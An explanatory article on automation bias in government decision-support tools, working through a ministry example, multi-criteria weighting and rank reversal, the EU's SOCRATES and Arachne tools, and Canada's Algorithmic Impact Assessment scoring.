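# Decision-support tools that compare options and score governance risk for officials, and the problem of automation bias

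## What are these tools, and what is automation bias?

A decision-support tool is software that informs a decision which a person still formally makes. Governments use such tools to compare and rank policies, suppliers or projects, and to score the risk that one of them is badly run. Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's output, where people ignore information that contradicts it or never look for any. It matters for these tools because an official can rely on a ranking a little, a lot or completely, and her signature on the decision doesn't show how much she did.

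Most of what follows uses an invented example. An official in a regional ministry has two hours to propose how the region will process applications for home-care allowances from next year, and she has three other files to finish. She has four options: keep the present system, build a new one in-house, buy one from a company, or join the neighbouring region's system. Her software shows a table with a row for each option, listing its cost, months to delivery, staff required, governance risk level and total score out of 100. The rows are ranked by total score, with the company's system first at 71 and the neighbour's second at 68. An auditor's letter, some way down the paper file, reports that the company lost a year of access logs at another client, but the table has no column for that.

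### Evidence, scores and recommendations

Her table mixes three outputs that a tool can also give separately, and they leave her very different amounts of work.

The columns for cost, months and staff show the evidence side by side, but nobody has weighed it for her yet. She has to decide whether the figures are sound, which columns matter, and whether a cheaper system is worth waiting an extra six months for.

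The total out of 100 is a score. Whoever set up the tool has already chosen what to count and how heavily to weight it, so she no longer needs to combine the columns herself. She still needs to find out what those choices were, what they left out, and how large a gap should be before it changes her mind, since a difference as small as 71 to 68 may mean nothing.

Some tools go further and recommend an option, such as buying the company's system. The official's formal task is then only to accept or reject the recommendation. She can accept it without explanation, but to reject it she must redo the comparison herself and defend the result to a superior who can see what the software recommended.

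In practice the categories overlap. A table sorted by total is close to a recommendation, since the top row looks like the answer even if the table doesn't include an instruction to choose it. A comparison tool (or comparison workbench) returns part of the judgement to the user by letting her change the ratings and weights and see how the order changes.

Arachne, a data-mining tool that the European Commission built for checks on EU spending, scores risk but leaves decisions to officials. According to a Council of the EU document, it uses public information and a set of risk indicators to identify projects, beneficiaries, contracts and contractors that are susceptible to fraud, conflicts of interest or other irregularities. It sends alerts to the paying agencies, which distribute the money, to supplement their own checks. It excludes nobody automatically, and an agency that receives an alert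 still has to work out whether anything is wrong.

### What "governance risk" refers to

"Governance risk" has no single agreed meaning. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its country indicators define governance as the "traditions and institutions by which authority in a country is exercised", and the indicators cover six dimensions, including political stability, and voice and accountability. Forest Trends (2017), an organisation that works on the timber trade, also assesses countries, but focuses on whether a timber-producing state enforces its own laws. It uses a corruption ranking as one component of that risk and acknowledges that corruption is an imperfect proxy for the whole. Canada's Institute on Governance locates governance risk in the public sector, and warns that risk managers who look only at their own organisation may fail to treat it as systematically as other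 risks. Arachne assesses individual projects or contracts.

For officials, the useful meaning is closer to Arachne's but a little wider. A governance risk score is a number or level representing the risk that a system, contract or institution is badly controlled. Officials use it to decide on scrutiny, funding or approval.

The differences can mislead anyone who reads only the column heading. Suppose the company in the example is rated "low" because the tool used the rating of the country where the company is based. That rating could be accurate for the country, but the lost access logs would not affect it.

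### Why governments want them

One motive for using these tools is consistency. Two officials can judge the same file differently, and one official can judge it differently on different days. A formula gives the same file the same score every time. But a formula that scores one type of supplier wrongly repeats that error in every office that uses it, whereas individual officials would have erred in different directions.

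These tools also help ministries use scarce inspectors efficiently, since no ministry can examine every contract closely. The European Commission's *What is ARACHNE?* page presents the successor tool, Arachne+, as a way to find higher-risk cases and so make controls more targeted and efficient. Member states will have to supply data to it from the 2028–2034 EU budget period.

Offices also want a record of their reasons, because auditors, courts and disappointed applicants ask why they did what they did. Software can keep that record, but doesn't always. According to the release notes *ARACHNE Difference between V1 2 4 and V2 0*, the tool recalculates its risks every week, and version 1.2.4 kept only the latest results. An agency that acted on a score in March could not have used the tool in June to show what the score had been. Version 2.0 logs every calculated score with the details behind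 it. The log doesn't record why an official agreed with a score, so officials have to write that down themselves.

### The ways of going wrong

Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on experiments with computer aids, divides the errors that automation bias produces into two types.

A commission error happens when a person follows incorrect advice from a machine. In the ministry, the official proposes the company's system because it is at the top of the table, although the auditor's letter is in her file. Skitka's definition covers people who see contrary evidence and disregard it, as well as people who act without checking.

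An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the neighbouring region's system might run on a licence that expires in eight months, but the table shows no warning, so the official never opens the licence.

Officials can also trust these tools too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is good. For example, an official might reject a sound ranking that he would have accepted from a consultant. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and discounting it otherwise. An official might cite a high risk score for a firm he distrusts, but blame bad data when a firm he likes gets the same score. Selective adherence is hard to see in averages, because an official who accepts half of a tool's scores can seem to be judging independently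 even if he accepts only the scores that match his beliefs.

Most of these ideas come from work on single events or cases, such as an alarm, a patient or a benefit claim, where a later fact can often show that the advice was wrong. When a tool ranks four policies, some mistakes are factual, like the missing logs. Others lie in the weights, and no measurement can prove that a tool gave cost too much importance. The term "commission error" therefore applies literally to policy comparisons only when a ranking rests on a false or missing fact, and is otherwise an analogy.

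### From control rooms to chatbots

The worry is older than current software. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the human operator.

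Bainbridge's argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and a working knowledge of the plant, which people build up only by running it and seeing the results. Since a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than average but, for lack of practice, has less. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

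Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge reports that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

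Even an operator who never tired would face what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" in monitoring the plant's computer. The plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, faster and taking more factors into account, so he cannot check its decisions by making them again. He can only judge whether they seem acceptable overall, and if human judgement was too weak for the task to begin with, it is unclear why his doubts should prevail over the computer's answer.

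The paper also briefly discusses computers that only give advice, much like decision-support tools. She argues that an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who worked out the action himself, and gets no practice in thinking. If he only passes instructions along, the computer might as well send them to a more reliable device. She adds that when a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them using methods and criteria, and at a pace, that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

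Bainbridge did not study a ministry, so how much of this applies to one is a matter of inference. The half-hour limit concerns watching dials, which officials do not do. The impossible task transfers better. If an office buys software because nobody can weigh forty criteria in their head, the official who approves the result cannot verify it that way either. She can check particular facts and ask whether the outcome is plausible. The loss of skill also seems likely to transfer, at least for recruits who approve rankings for years without ever having compared options unaided.

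In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency (poor monitoring of an automated system) and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately. They proposed a single explanation for both, based on attention. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. An official with three other files is in roughly that position. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) define an irony as a solution that makes its problem worse, and apply the idea to their own field's standard remedies, including training, procedures and automation. A rule that an official must countersign every score could become such an irony if it leads everyone else to stop checking and she signs without reading.

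The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. An international group of researchers wrote it, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy because the bias discourages people from reasoning and verifying for themselves. It traces the problem from older, non-AI systems in aviation and monitoring to AI-assisted medical diagnosis and everyday chatbots. In one study it cites, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions the chatbot suggested, both in the text and in their own views. Another finding is consistent with Bainbridge's point about lost skill. Three months after a clinic introduced AI support, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%.

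The authors caution that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and whether the user has to answer for the result. They list the shortage of long-term studies and of data on real use among the main gaps in the evidence. The settings they describe are also quite different from a ministry choosing between policies.

### Why people defer

Researchers usually explain automation bias in two ways. People may skip checking to save effort, because an answer already on the screen makes checking feel unnecessary, or they may think the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Bengio and colleagues give both explanations and cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants that supports each. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI.

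Under both explanations the ministry official signs, but for different reasons. An official who is saving effort never reaches the auditor's letter. One who trusts the software reads the letter but assumes the tool has already taken it into account. Moving the letter to the top of the file would help the first official but do little for the second, who needs to know which data the score includes.

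Some of Skitka's evidence suggests that automation bias doesn't require high trust. Her participants, students doing a simulated flight task, knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the computer aid was not, and on average they underestimated the aid's reliability. They still followed the aid most of the time when it contradicted the gauges. Saving effort explains this more easily than awe of the machine, since a tracking task occupied them throughout.

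### When following the tool makes sense

Following a tool that is usually right is not in itself a bias. In a hypothetical example, a tool picks the best option in 90 files out of 100, and an official working alone does so in 80. If she accepts every recommendation, she gets 90 right, and if she overrides the tool without good reason, she will probably do worse. Her deference is undue in those of the ten remaining files where she had, or could easily have got, information that exposed the mistake. If she corrects five of the tool's mistakes and overrides none of its correct recommendations, she gets 95 right, more than she or the tool would alone.

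Checking a tool's output takes work, though, which can cancel out the tool's benefit. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without, because the operator still made the decisions himself and checking the computer only added to his workload. An aid can also improve a person's overall performance while biasing some of their decisions. Skitka's participants did better overall with the aid than without it, but missed more of the events it failed to flag.

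So a high acceptance rate proves very little. If officials accept 95% of a tool's recommendations, the tool may be excellent or the officials may have stopped reading, and the only way to tell is to look at what they do when the tool is wrong. An office can sometimes discover errors in single cases afterwards, for instance when an appeal overturns a benefit decision, but it usually can't for policies. The region will adopt one of the four systems and never learn how the other three would have turned out, so nobody can establish whether the ranking deserves the trust that a record of 90 in 100 would justify. The official can still check before five o'clock whether the facts in the table are true, whether any are missing, and whether she would defend the weights as her own.

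## How does a comparison tool turn several options into a ranking?

The total out of 100 in the official's table usually comes from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods that rate options on several criteria, weight the criteria and combine the results. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) sets out a simple version for civil servants, with a worked example small enough to recompute by hand.

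### Criteria and ratings

Officials, experts and people with a stake in the decision first agree on criteria for what a good option would achieve, and keep only those on which the options differ. In the UK example, officials want to boost innovation in high-end manufacturing, and their criteria include research benefits, long-term jobs and protection of export markets.

The criteria should also be independent of each other. If a participant answers "it depends" when asked to judge one of them, they may not be. Suppose the home-care official can't decide how much a six-month delay matters until she knows how long the present system will last. A weighted total would mislead her, because it gives a month of delay the same value whatever the other columns contain. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the UK civil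 service, advises analysts to redefine the criteria when this happens, since the formulas for handling dependence are more complicated.

Each option then gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each criterion. The best option on the list gets 100, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between. Where there is a measured quantity, software can work out the rating without asking anyone:

rating = 100 × (distance from the worst option) ÷ (distance between worst and best)

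If the in-house system would take 24 months, the neighbour's 12, the company's 6, and keeping the present system no time, their speed ratings are 0, 50, 75 and 100.

This conversion assumes that every month saved is worth the same. More careful analysts replace the straight line with a curve, called a value function. They draw it by asking participants for midpoints, such as the level halfway in value between the worst and the best. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis response service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The UK government's "light touch" version uses the straight line.

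Some criteria have no natural measure, such as how easy the forms are for an 85-year-old applicant. For these, a workshop of experts or, more recently, a language model has to place each option between the best and the worst by judgement. The Analysis Function wants experts to judge how well an option performs and decision-makers to judge how much that performance matters. A direct rating mixes these two judgements. At worst, participants write down scores with very little shared idea of what the scores mean.

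The zero on these scales is arbitrary. An option rated 0 for speed is the slowest on the list, but it may still be quick. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so an option rated 80 does not have twice the benefit of one rated 40. The same is true of totals. The gap between 71 and 68 in the ministry's table is 3% of the gap between an imaginary option that is worst on everything and one that is best on everything.

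### Swing weights

The UK government rejects weighting criteria by asking people how important each one is, because a weight should also reflect how much the options differ on that criterion. It gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety can't help them choose, and its weight should be low.

A large weight on safety would do harm here because the ratings always put 100 points between the least safe and the safest car, however small the real difference. A trivial difference in crash tests could then decide the purchase.

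A swing weight reflects how much the gap between the best and worst options on a criterion matters. The Government Analysis Function suggests finding it with imaginary options, each best on one criterion and worst on all the others. Participants rank these options and then rate them. The most valuable swing gets 100, a swing that matters half as much gets 50, and the analyst divides each rating by the total. Ranking comes first because people give much the same order when asked again, while their direct ratings vary more.

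Swing weights depend on how much the options differ on each criterion. If the tool lists all four home-care systems as "low" governance risk, governance should get almost no weight in this choice, however much the ministry cares about it. If the official then reads the auditor's letter about the lost access logs and changes the company's level to "high", the options differ widely on governance. Unless she also raises the weight, the correction will barely change the total.

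### The weighted sum

The usual formula for the total is a weighted sum:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

V is an option's total, each v is its rating on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. The UK government's example has four options, four criteria and two sets of weights. The weights are given as percentages, in the same order as the criteria.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Total at 25/50/10/15 | Total at 20/60/10/10 |
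|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 | 82.5 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 | 83 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 32.5 | 27 |

With the first weights, A gets 25 points from criterion 1, 37.5 from criterion 2, 7.5 from criterion 3 and 15 from criterion 4, for a total of 85. C totals 78.5, including 50 points from criterion 2, where it is the best option.

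The second set of weights is for a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether changing the ratings or weights changes the ranking. Raising the weight of criterion 2 to 60% puts C ahead of A, by 83 to 82.5. The UK government calls this difference marginal and suggests that the participants discuss A and C further. B and D are far behind with either set of weights.

If criterion 2's weight w rises and the other three weights shrink in proportion, A's total is 95 − 20w and C's is 57 + 43w. The totals are equal when w is about 0.603, so C leads once criterion 2 carries more than about 60.3% of the weight. At exactly 60%, A would still lead by 83 to 82.8. C's half-point lead in the table is therefore partly due to how the other weights changed, since criterion 4 lost a third of its weight while criterion 3 lost none.

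A threshold like this is more useful to an official than a bare ranking. She doesn't have to defend a weight of 50% against one of 52%, because both give the same order. She only has to ask whether anyone involved could reasonably give criterion 2 a weight above 60%.

### A wrong number inside a good-looking total

The UK example seems to contain a mistake. The guidance gives C a score of 40 on criterion 1 in the "completed set of scores", just before it introduces the weights, but 80 in the tables with the weights. It doesn't explain the change.

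If 40 is the right figure, C scores 68.5 with the first weights and 75 with the second. A then leads by 16.5 and 7.5 points respectively, so C trails in both of the guidance's scenarios. C would lead only if criterion 2 had a weight above about 69.9%, with the other weights reduced in proportion. This makes the suggestion that participants discuss A and C further look much weaker.

Nobody could notice this from the totals, because 78.5 looks as plausible as 68.5 and C comes second in the first ranking either way. Changing the weights doesn't expose it either, because every new run uses the same 80. If 40 was correct, an official who chose C because it led with the second weights would have made a commission error in the literal sense.

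One of the UK government's steps could have caught the error. Before the sensitivity analysis, the facilitator explains how much each criterion contributed to each option's total. Criterion 1 adds 20 points to C's total if C is rated 80, and 10 if C is rated 40. Someone who remembered rating C below D on that criterion might have objected. People can't make this check if the tool displays only the total.

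### What happens when the list of options changes

The best and worst options on the list set each scale, so adding an option can change the order of the others, which analysts call rank reversal. Adding an invented option to the UK example can show this. Suppose criterion 2 counts long-term jobs, and C would create 1,000, A 750, B 200 and D none, which fits the ratings in the table. Under the second set of weights, C leads A by half a point.

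Now somebody proposes option E. It would create 1,500 jobs, one and a half times as many as C, but it ties with B as the worst option on the other three criteria. E now scores 100 on criterion 2, so C's rating there drops from 100 to 66.7 and A's from 75 to 50, although neither option has changed.

| Option | Before E | With E, old weights | With E, weights set again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.5 | 67.5 | 63.5 |
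| C | 83 | 63 | 63.8 |
| E | not on the list | 60 | 69.2 |

With the old weights, A overtakes C, and E comes third. A minister who had been ready to approve C would now see A ranked first because of an option she may never have intended to choose.

The mistake is keeping the old weights. The 60% for criterion 2 reflected the value of going from no jobs to 1,000. The swing is now from none to 1,500, so if every job is worth the same, the criterion should get 1.5 times its old weight. Its weight becomes 90 against 20, 10 and 10 for the others, or about 69% after dividing by the new sum. C is then ahead of A again, and E, which ranked behind both under the old weights, comes first. If participants value the last 500 jobs less than the first 1,000, the weight should rise by less, and E might not win. Only the participants can make that judgment, so the software has to prompt them for it.

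Removing an option can cause the same problem. B is worse than A on all four criteria, so it can't win with any weights, but it sets the zero on three of the scales. Deleting B and rescaling, while keeping the second set of weights, puts A ahead of C by 80.8 to 70, although C led before. Reducing the weights on those three scales in line with their smaller swings puts C back in front, by 79 to 78.4.

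This matters for software that comes with default weights, because if the tool stretches its scales to fit whatever options the user types in, weights from last year's comparison have no clear meaning this year. The Government Analysis Function describes an alternative called a "global" scale, whose limits analysts set without reference to the options on the list. With a fixed range of 0 to 2,000 jobs, adding E would not change any other option's rating. The drawback is that analysts must decide what range is of interest before they have seen all the options. The Function also lets them extend a scale above 100 for an option that falls outside it. On the old scale, E would have rated 150 on criterion 2 and scored 90 in total, ahead of C and A.

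### Strengths that pay for weaknesses

A weighted sum also lets a strength make up for a weakness, however carefully the weights are chosen. With the first set of UK weights, one point on criterion 2 is worth two points on criterion 1. In the ministry's case, a low enough price can make up for lost access logs, and the total of 71 doesn't show that it did.

People often want strengths to offset weaknesses, since most decisions involve giving up some of one thing for another, and a method that prohibited this would be useless for them. But some weaknesses should rule an option out. The simplest remedy is to set a minimum on the criterion and remove any option that falls short before calculating totals. If the ministry requires complete access logs, the company's system is removed at this stage.

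Another remedy is to combine the criteria differently. Outranking methods compare options in pairs and measure how much of the weight favours one option over the other. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, built a tool that works this way, called SOCRATES ("social multi-criteria assessment of European policies"). The OECD, in *The European Commission's Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation methodology and SOCRATES tool*, dates it to 2017. SOCRATES uses social multi-criteria evaluation, a version of MCDA for public policy that considers effects on different social groups as well as technical criteria.

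### How SOCRATES ranks

SOCRATES keeps each criterion in its own unit. The European Commission's *Decision Analysis Lab* page presents this as a form of transparency, because users see the original figures without conversion into money or another common measure. In an example from the *SOCRATES Manual* (Munda, Azzini and colleagues, 2022), the owners of a block of flats choose whether to use about 500 square metres of shared ground for a garden, a playground, a car park, a paved area, or a vegetable garden with an orchard. Running costs appear in euros a year, while space for recreation gets a verbal rating such as "very good" or "fairly bad". Users can enter an uncertain cost as a range or a probability distribution.

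The software then compares the options in pairs on one criterion. For measured criteria, the user can set one threshold above which a difference counts as a clear preference and another below which it counts as none. The garden costs €4,000 a year to run and the playground €6,000, so the software records a clear preference for the garden. The car park costs €300 and the paved area €500, which is close enough that the software treats them as partly equal.

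Next, the tool adds up the weights of the criteria that favour each option in a pair. When the economic, social and environmental dimensions have equal weight, the garden beats the playground on criteria that carry about two thirds of the total weight. The vegetable garden beats the garden by a similar share and beats the playground on every criterion.

SOCRATES combines the comparisons between pairs of options into a single ranking using the Kemeny rule from voting theory. For each possible ranking, it adds up the support for placing each option above those ranked below it, then picks the ranking with the highest total. Four options have 24 possible rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million, so Munda and colleagues needed a special algorithm to find the best one.

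The UK table shows how different the results can be. If we leave out the thresholds and treat the second set of weights as votes, C beats A by 60 to 40, because it wins on criterion 2 and loses on the rest. The size of its loss on criterion 1 doesn't matter, so the doubtful 40 or 80 doesn't affect this pair. The full order is C, A, B, D. B comes ahead of D, although the weighted sum gave B 12 points and D 27. D is far better than B on three criteria, but B has 20 points to D's zero on criterion 2, which has 60% of the vote.

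This is a serious drawback of refusing compensation. When one criterion has more than half the weight, this rule, without thresholds, ranks the options by that criterion alone. A weighted sum at least takes D's large leads into account.

Weights also mean something different in a pairwise vote. In a weighted sum, a weight is a rate of exchange between points on different scales, so it has to reflect the size of the swing. In a pairwise vote, the size of a lead mostly doesn't count, so a weight in SOCRATES can stand for the importance of a criterion. The UK government forbids using weights this way in weighted sums. The European Commission's inventory of policy models lists whether to treat weights as trade-offs or as importance among the contested choices in the method. The family with the similar cars needs protection in SOCRATES too, but the thresholds provide it. Without them, a slightly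 safer car would get the whole vote for safety.

### Who gains, and how stable the order is

SOCRATES also has an equity analysis, which the weighted sum lacks. The user lists the groups affected, gives each a weight, and enters how good or bad each option is for each group. The tool uses these entries to produce a separate ranking and a tree diagram showing which groups have similar positions and might form a coalition. In the block of flats, the groups include the shopkeepers on the ground floor, the professional consultants above them and the residents of each upper floor. For the home-care allowances, they might be applicants, care workers and ministry staff. An average over all the groups would hide the fact that a system is cheap for the ministry but hard for applicants who have no computer.

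In its sensitivity analyses, SOCRATES leaves out each criterion and dimension in turn. It also raises single weights up to 50%, just short of the point where one criterion could dictate the result. Then it draws 1,500 sets of weights, varying all the weights at once over the whole range, including cases in which one criterion has all the weight, and reports how often each option takes each place in the ranking.

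In the manual's example, the vegetable garden comes first in all 18 rankings that leave out or isolate a criterion or dimension, and in 99.8% of those that change the weight of one criterion. When the weights of the groups change instead, the car park comes first in 75% of rankings, the garden in 22.06% and the vegetable garden in only 2.94%. The technical criteria clearly favour the vegetable garden, but the choice still depends on whose interests count most, which an owner who tested only the criteria would not see.

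Munda and colleagues write that the tool is meant to improve policymakers' understanding and should not replace them. The OECD describes the final ranking as the best compromise given the weights, assumptions and other inputs, not as an ideal solution.

### What governments let a ranking decide

The UK and the Commission use these rankings at different points in a decision. UK departments must follow the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising public spending, for significant proposals. The current edition is the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), dated 5 February 2026. The government has withdrawn the earlier editions, according to its web page *The Green Book* (2013), updated the same day.

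The 2026 edition of the Green Book divides an appraisal into a longlist stage, where officials narrow many options down to about five, and a shortlist stage, where they analyse those in detail. For the longlist, officials can use MCDA for complex technical trade-offs, with the support of an expert facilitator, but the Green Book recommends another method, which sorts components of the options into red, amber and green. For the shortlist, they must use cost-benefit analysis, which puts effects into money where possible, or cost-effectiveness analysis, where the benefits can't be put into money. The ranking by value for each pound doesn't settle the choice, because officials also have to consider risks, effects without a price, and who gains and loses.

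The Green Book recommends against multi-criteria analysis (MCA), its term for simple weighting and scoring without an objective basis. MCA is easily confused with multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) because the names are similar and both can show the same table, formula and total on a screen. They differ in the question people answered when they set the weights. An official who receives a ranked table can find out which method produced it by asking who set the weights and whether they had these particular options in mind.

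The Government Analysis Function adds that cost should stay out of the MCDA. Analysts plot the benefit score against the cost, and decision-makers judge whether the extra benefit of a more expensive option is worth the extra money. In the ministry's table, cost is one of the columns that make up the total, so somebody has already decided how many points a million euros is worth, and the official can't separate that judgement from the rest. Under UK rules, she couldn't use the table to make the final choice between the four systems in any case.

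The Commission gives SOCRATES a larger role. Its staff use the tool to rank the policy options themselves in impact assessments, the studies that accompany proposals for new EU law. In a record on rules for substances of human origin, such as blood and tissue for medical use, the European Commission (2022) lists ranking, sensitivity analysis and equity analysis among the tool's uses. In another, on design rules for space heaters, the European Commission (2024) credits SOCRATES with ranking the alternatives and so providing "an appropriate justification" for the one chosen. These are the Commission's own accounts of its tool. They establish that officials used it, but not whether the ranking led to the choice or justified one already made.

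### Does structured comparison improve decisions?

Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, argues that the method makes people state their criteria and weights, so that others can challenge them. Danielson adds that it counts effects without a price alongside those with one, and lets groups in conflict see why they rank the options differently. These claims are plausible, and the arithmetic above supports the first, since readers can find the suspicious 80 only because somebody published the ratings.

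His evidence that the method improves decisions is thinner and consists largely of cases. In one, researchers added social and environmental criteria to an analysis of flood policy in Vietnam that had considered only economic damage, and concluded that the broader analysis gave more insight and fairer outcomes. In another, a panel with opposing interests assessed options for genetically modified crops and came away with a clearer understanding of where they disagreed, but no winning option. As he describes them, neither case shows what the same people would have decided without the method, or whether the decision turned out better.

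Researchers could give two groups of officials the same file with a false figure planted in it, have one group build a weighted table and the other write a memo, and count how many people in each group notice the error. They could also test whether two groups working separately from the same file rank the options in the same order. These tests are narrower than checking a policy choice against the options it rejected, which nobody can do. If the weighted table made the false figure harder to notice, it would need large benefits elsewhere to compensate.

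The method also has drawbacks. The UK government advises using trained facilitators and setting aside at least half a day for all but the simplest rating workshops, but the home-care official has two hours. In one case Danielson cites, participants refused to accept that a single phrase or number could describe an effect that is hard to measure. He replies that newer methods can work with rough orderings and ranges instead of exact numbers.

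Few governments routinely use multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which Danielson attributes mainly to culture and institutions. He argues that experts don't want to share influence, politicians want to keep their freedom to decide, and the law often requires cost-benefit analysis but seldom anything like MCDA. He may be right, but another possible explanation is that officials tried the method and found that a day of workshops seldom changed their minds. We can't distinguish between these explanations using case studies by people who favour the method.

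## How is governance risk turned into a score?

The ministry's table has a column for governance risk, and the formula for the total uses entries such as "low" without checking them. Somebody produced each entry earlier with another formula, which the official has probably never seen. Governments use quite different formulas to score the risk of an automated system, a country's institutions and a single contract.

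### A questionnaire for automated systems

Since April 2019, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a risk level, before they start using an automated decision system. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines such a system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so the definition includes decision-support tools. But the directive applies only to decisions and assessments about clients. A department would need to complete the questionnaire for software that processes home-care applications, but not for a table that compares four such systems.

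The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page dated May 2026, lists 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The raw impact score is the sum of the points for each answer to the risk questions.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
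| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions ask what the department has done to manage the risks, such as consulting outsiders, testing data for bias or setting up an appeal process. The answers earn up to 77 points on a separate scale. If a department gets at least 80% of those points, the tool deducts 15% from its raw score. Otherwise, the raw score does not change.

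The mitigation rule reduces a raw score by 15% if a department has at least 62 mitigation points, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With 61 points, a system with a raw score of 49, or 29% of the maximum, is in the second of the four impact levels. A 62nd point lowers its score to 41.65, or 24.6%, which moves it to the first level.

The level determines what the department must do. The table below gives the cut-offs with the main duties from the 2023 directive.

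| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little to none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
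| Explanation | General, published | To each client refused a benefit | To each client refused a benefit | To each client refused a benefit |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board (a cabinet committee) |

Carrying out these duties doesn't lower the level, which only a new assessment can change. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, so current duties may differ in detail. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the previous autumn, proposed extending several duties to Level I, including notice to clients, staff training and approval by a senior official.

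### One assessment, recalculated

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a system for employment insurance, which pays people who lose their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate it. The department receives about 300,000 of these tasks a year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. It trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the claims where the model predicted no change, and officers could concentrate on the rest.

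The department's answers gave a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, apparently the one with a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page.

| Risk area | Points | Maximum | Answers that earned points |
|---|---|---|---|
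| Project | 2 | 27 | Service would be slow without the system |
| System | 0 | 0 | None possible |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | None |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | Concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | 42 | Partial automation (2), and seven answers at 1 point each, such as "reversible" and "little to no impact" |
| Data | 18 | 44 | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), and five smaller items |
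| Total | 30 | 126 | |

The system scored 30 out of 126 risk points, or 23.8%, just under the cut-off for Level II. Its mitigation score was 63% of the maximum, below the 80% needed for a deduction, so the tool deducted nothing. Three more risk points would have put the system over the cut-off, at 26.2%.

A different answer to one question could have supplied the missing points. The department answered "no" when asked whether the algorithm would be difficult to interpret or explain, which earned no points. In the mitigation section, it also answered "no" when asked whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations. Officers can't easily follow one result through many decision trees, so a "yes" to the first question would have been at least as plausible. The algorithm area had two questions and a maximum of six points. If each was worth three, a "yes" would have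 moved the system to Level II, where the department would have needed an outside expert to review it.

Some of the other answers also look weak. The department reported that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points, and later that its information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other, which earned a mitigation point. These answers contradict each other as written, although correcting either one would leave the level unchanged. The department also gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to six different questions. One of them was why the effects on people's rights would be small, but the paragraph doesn't mention rights.

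In its most important answer, the department rated the effect on people's economic interests as little or none, on the grounds that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly "at a rate of 90%". It acknowledged that, at worst, the model could label a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more. If the 90% means that nine in ten "unchanged" labels are right, then 1,000 of every 10,000 claims closed this way should have changed, some of them upwards. The department planned random manual checks of these claims. An officer would also recalculate any claim the client asked about, but clients who don't know they are owed more have little reason to ask.

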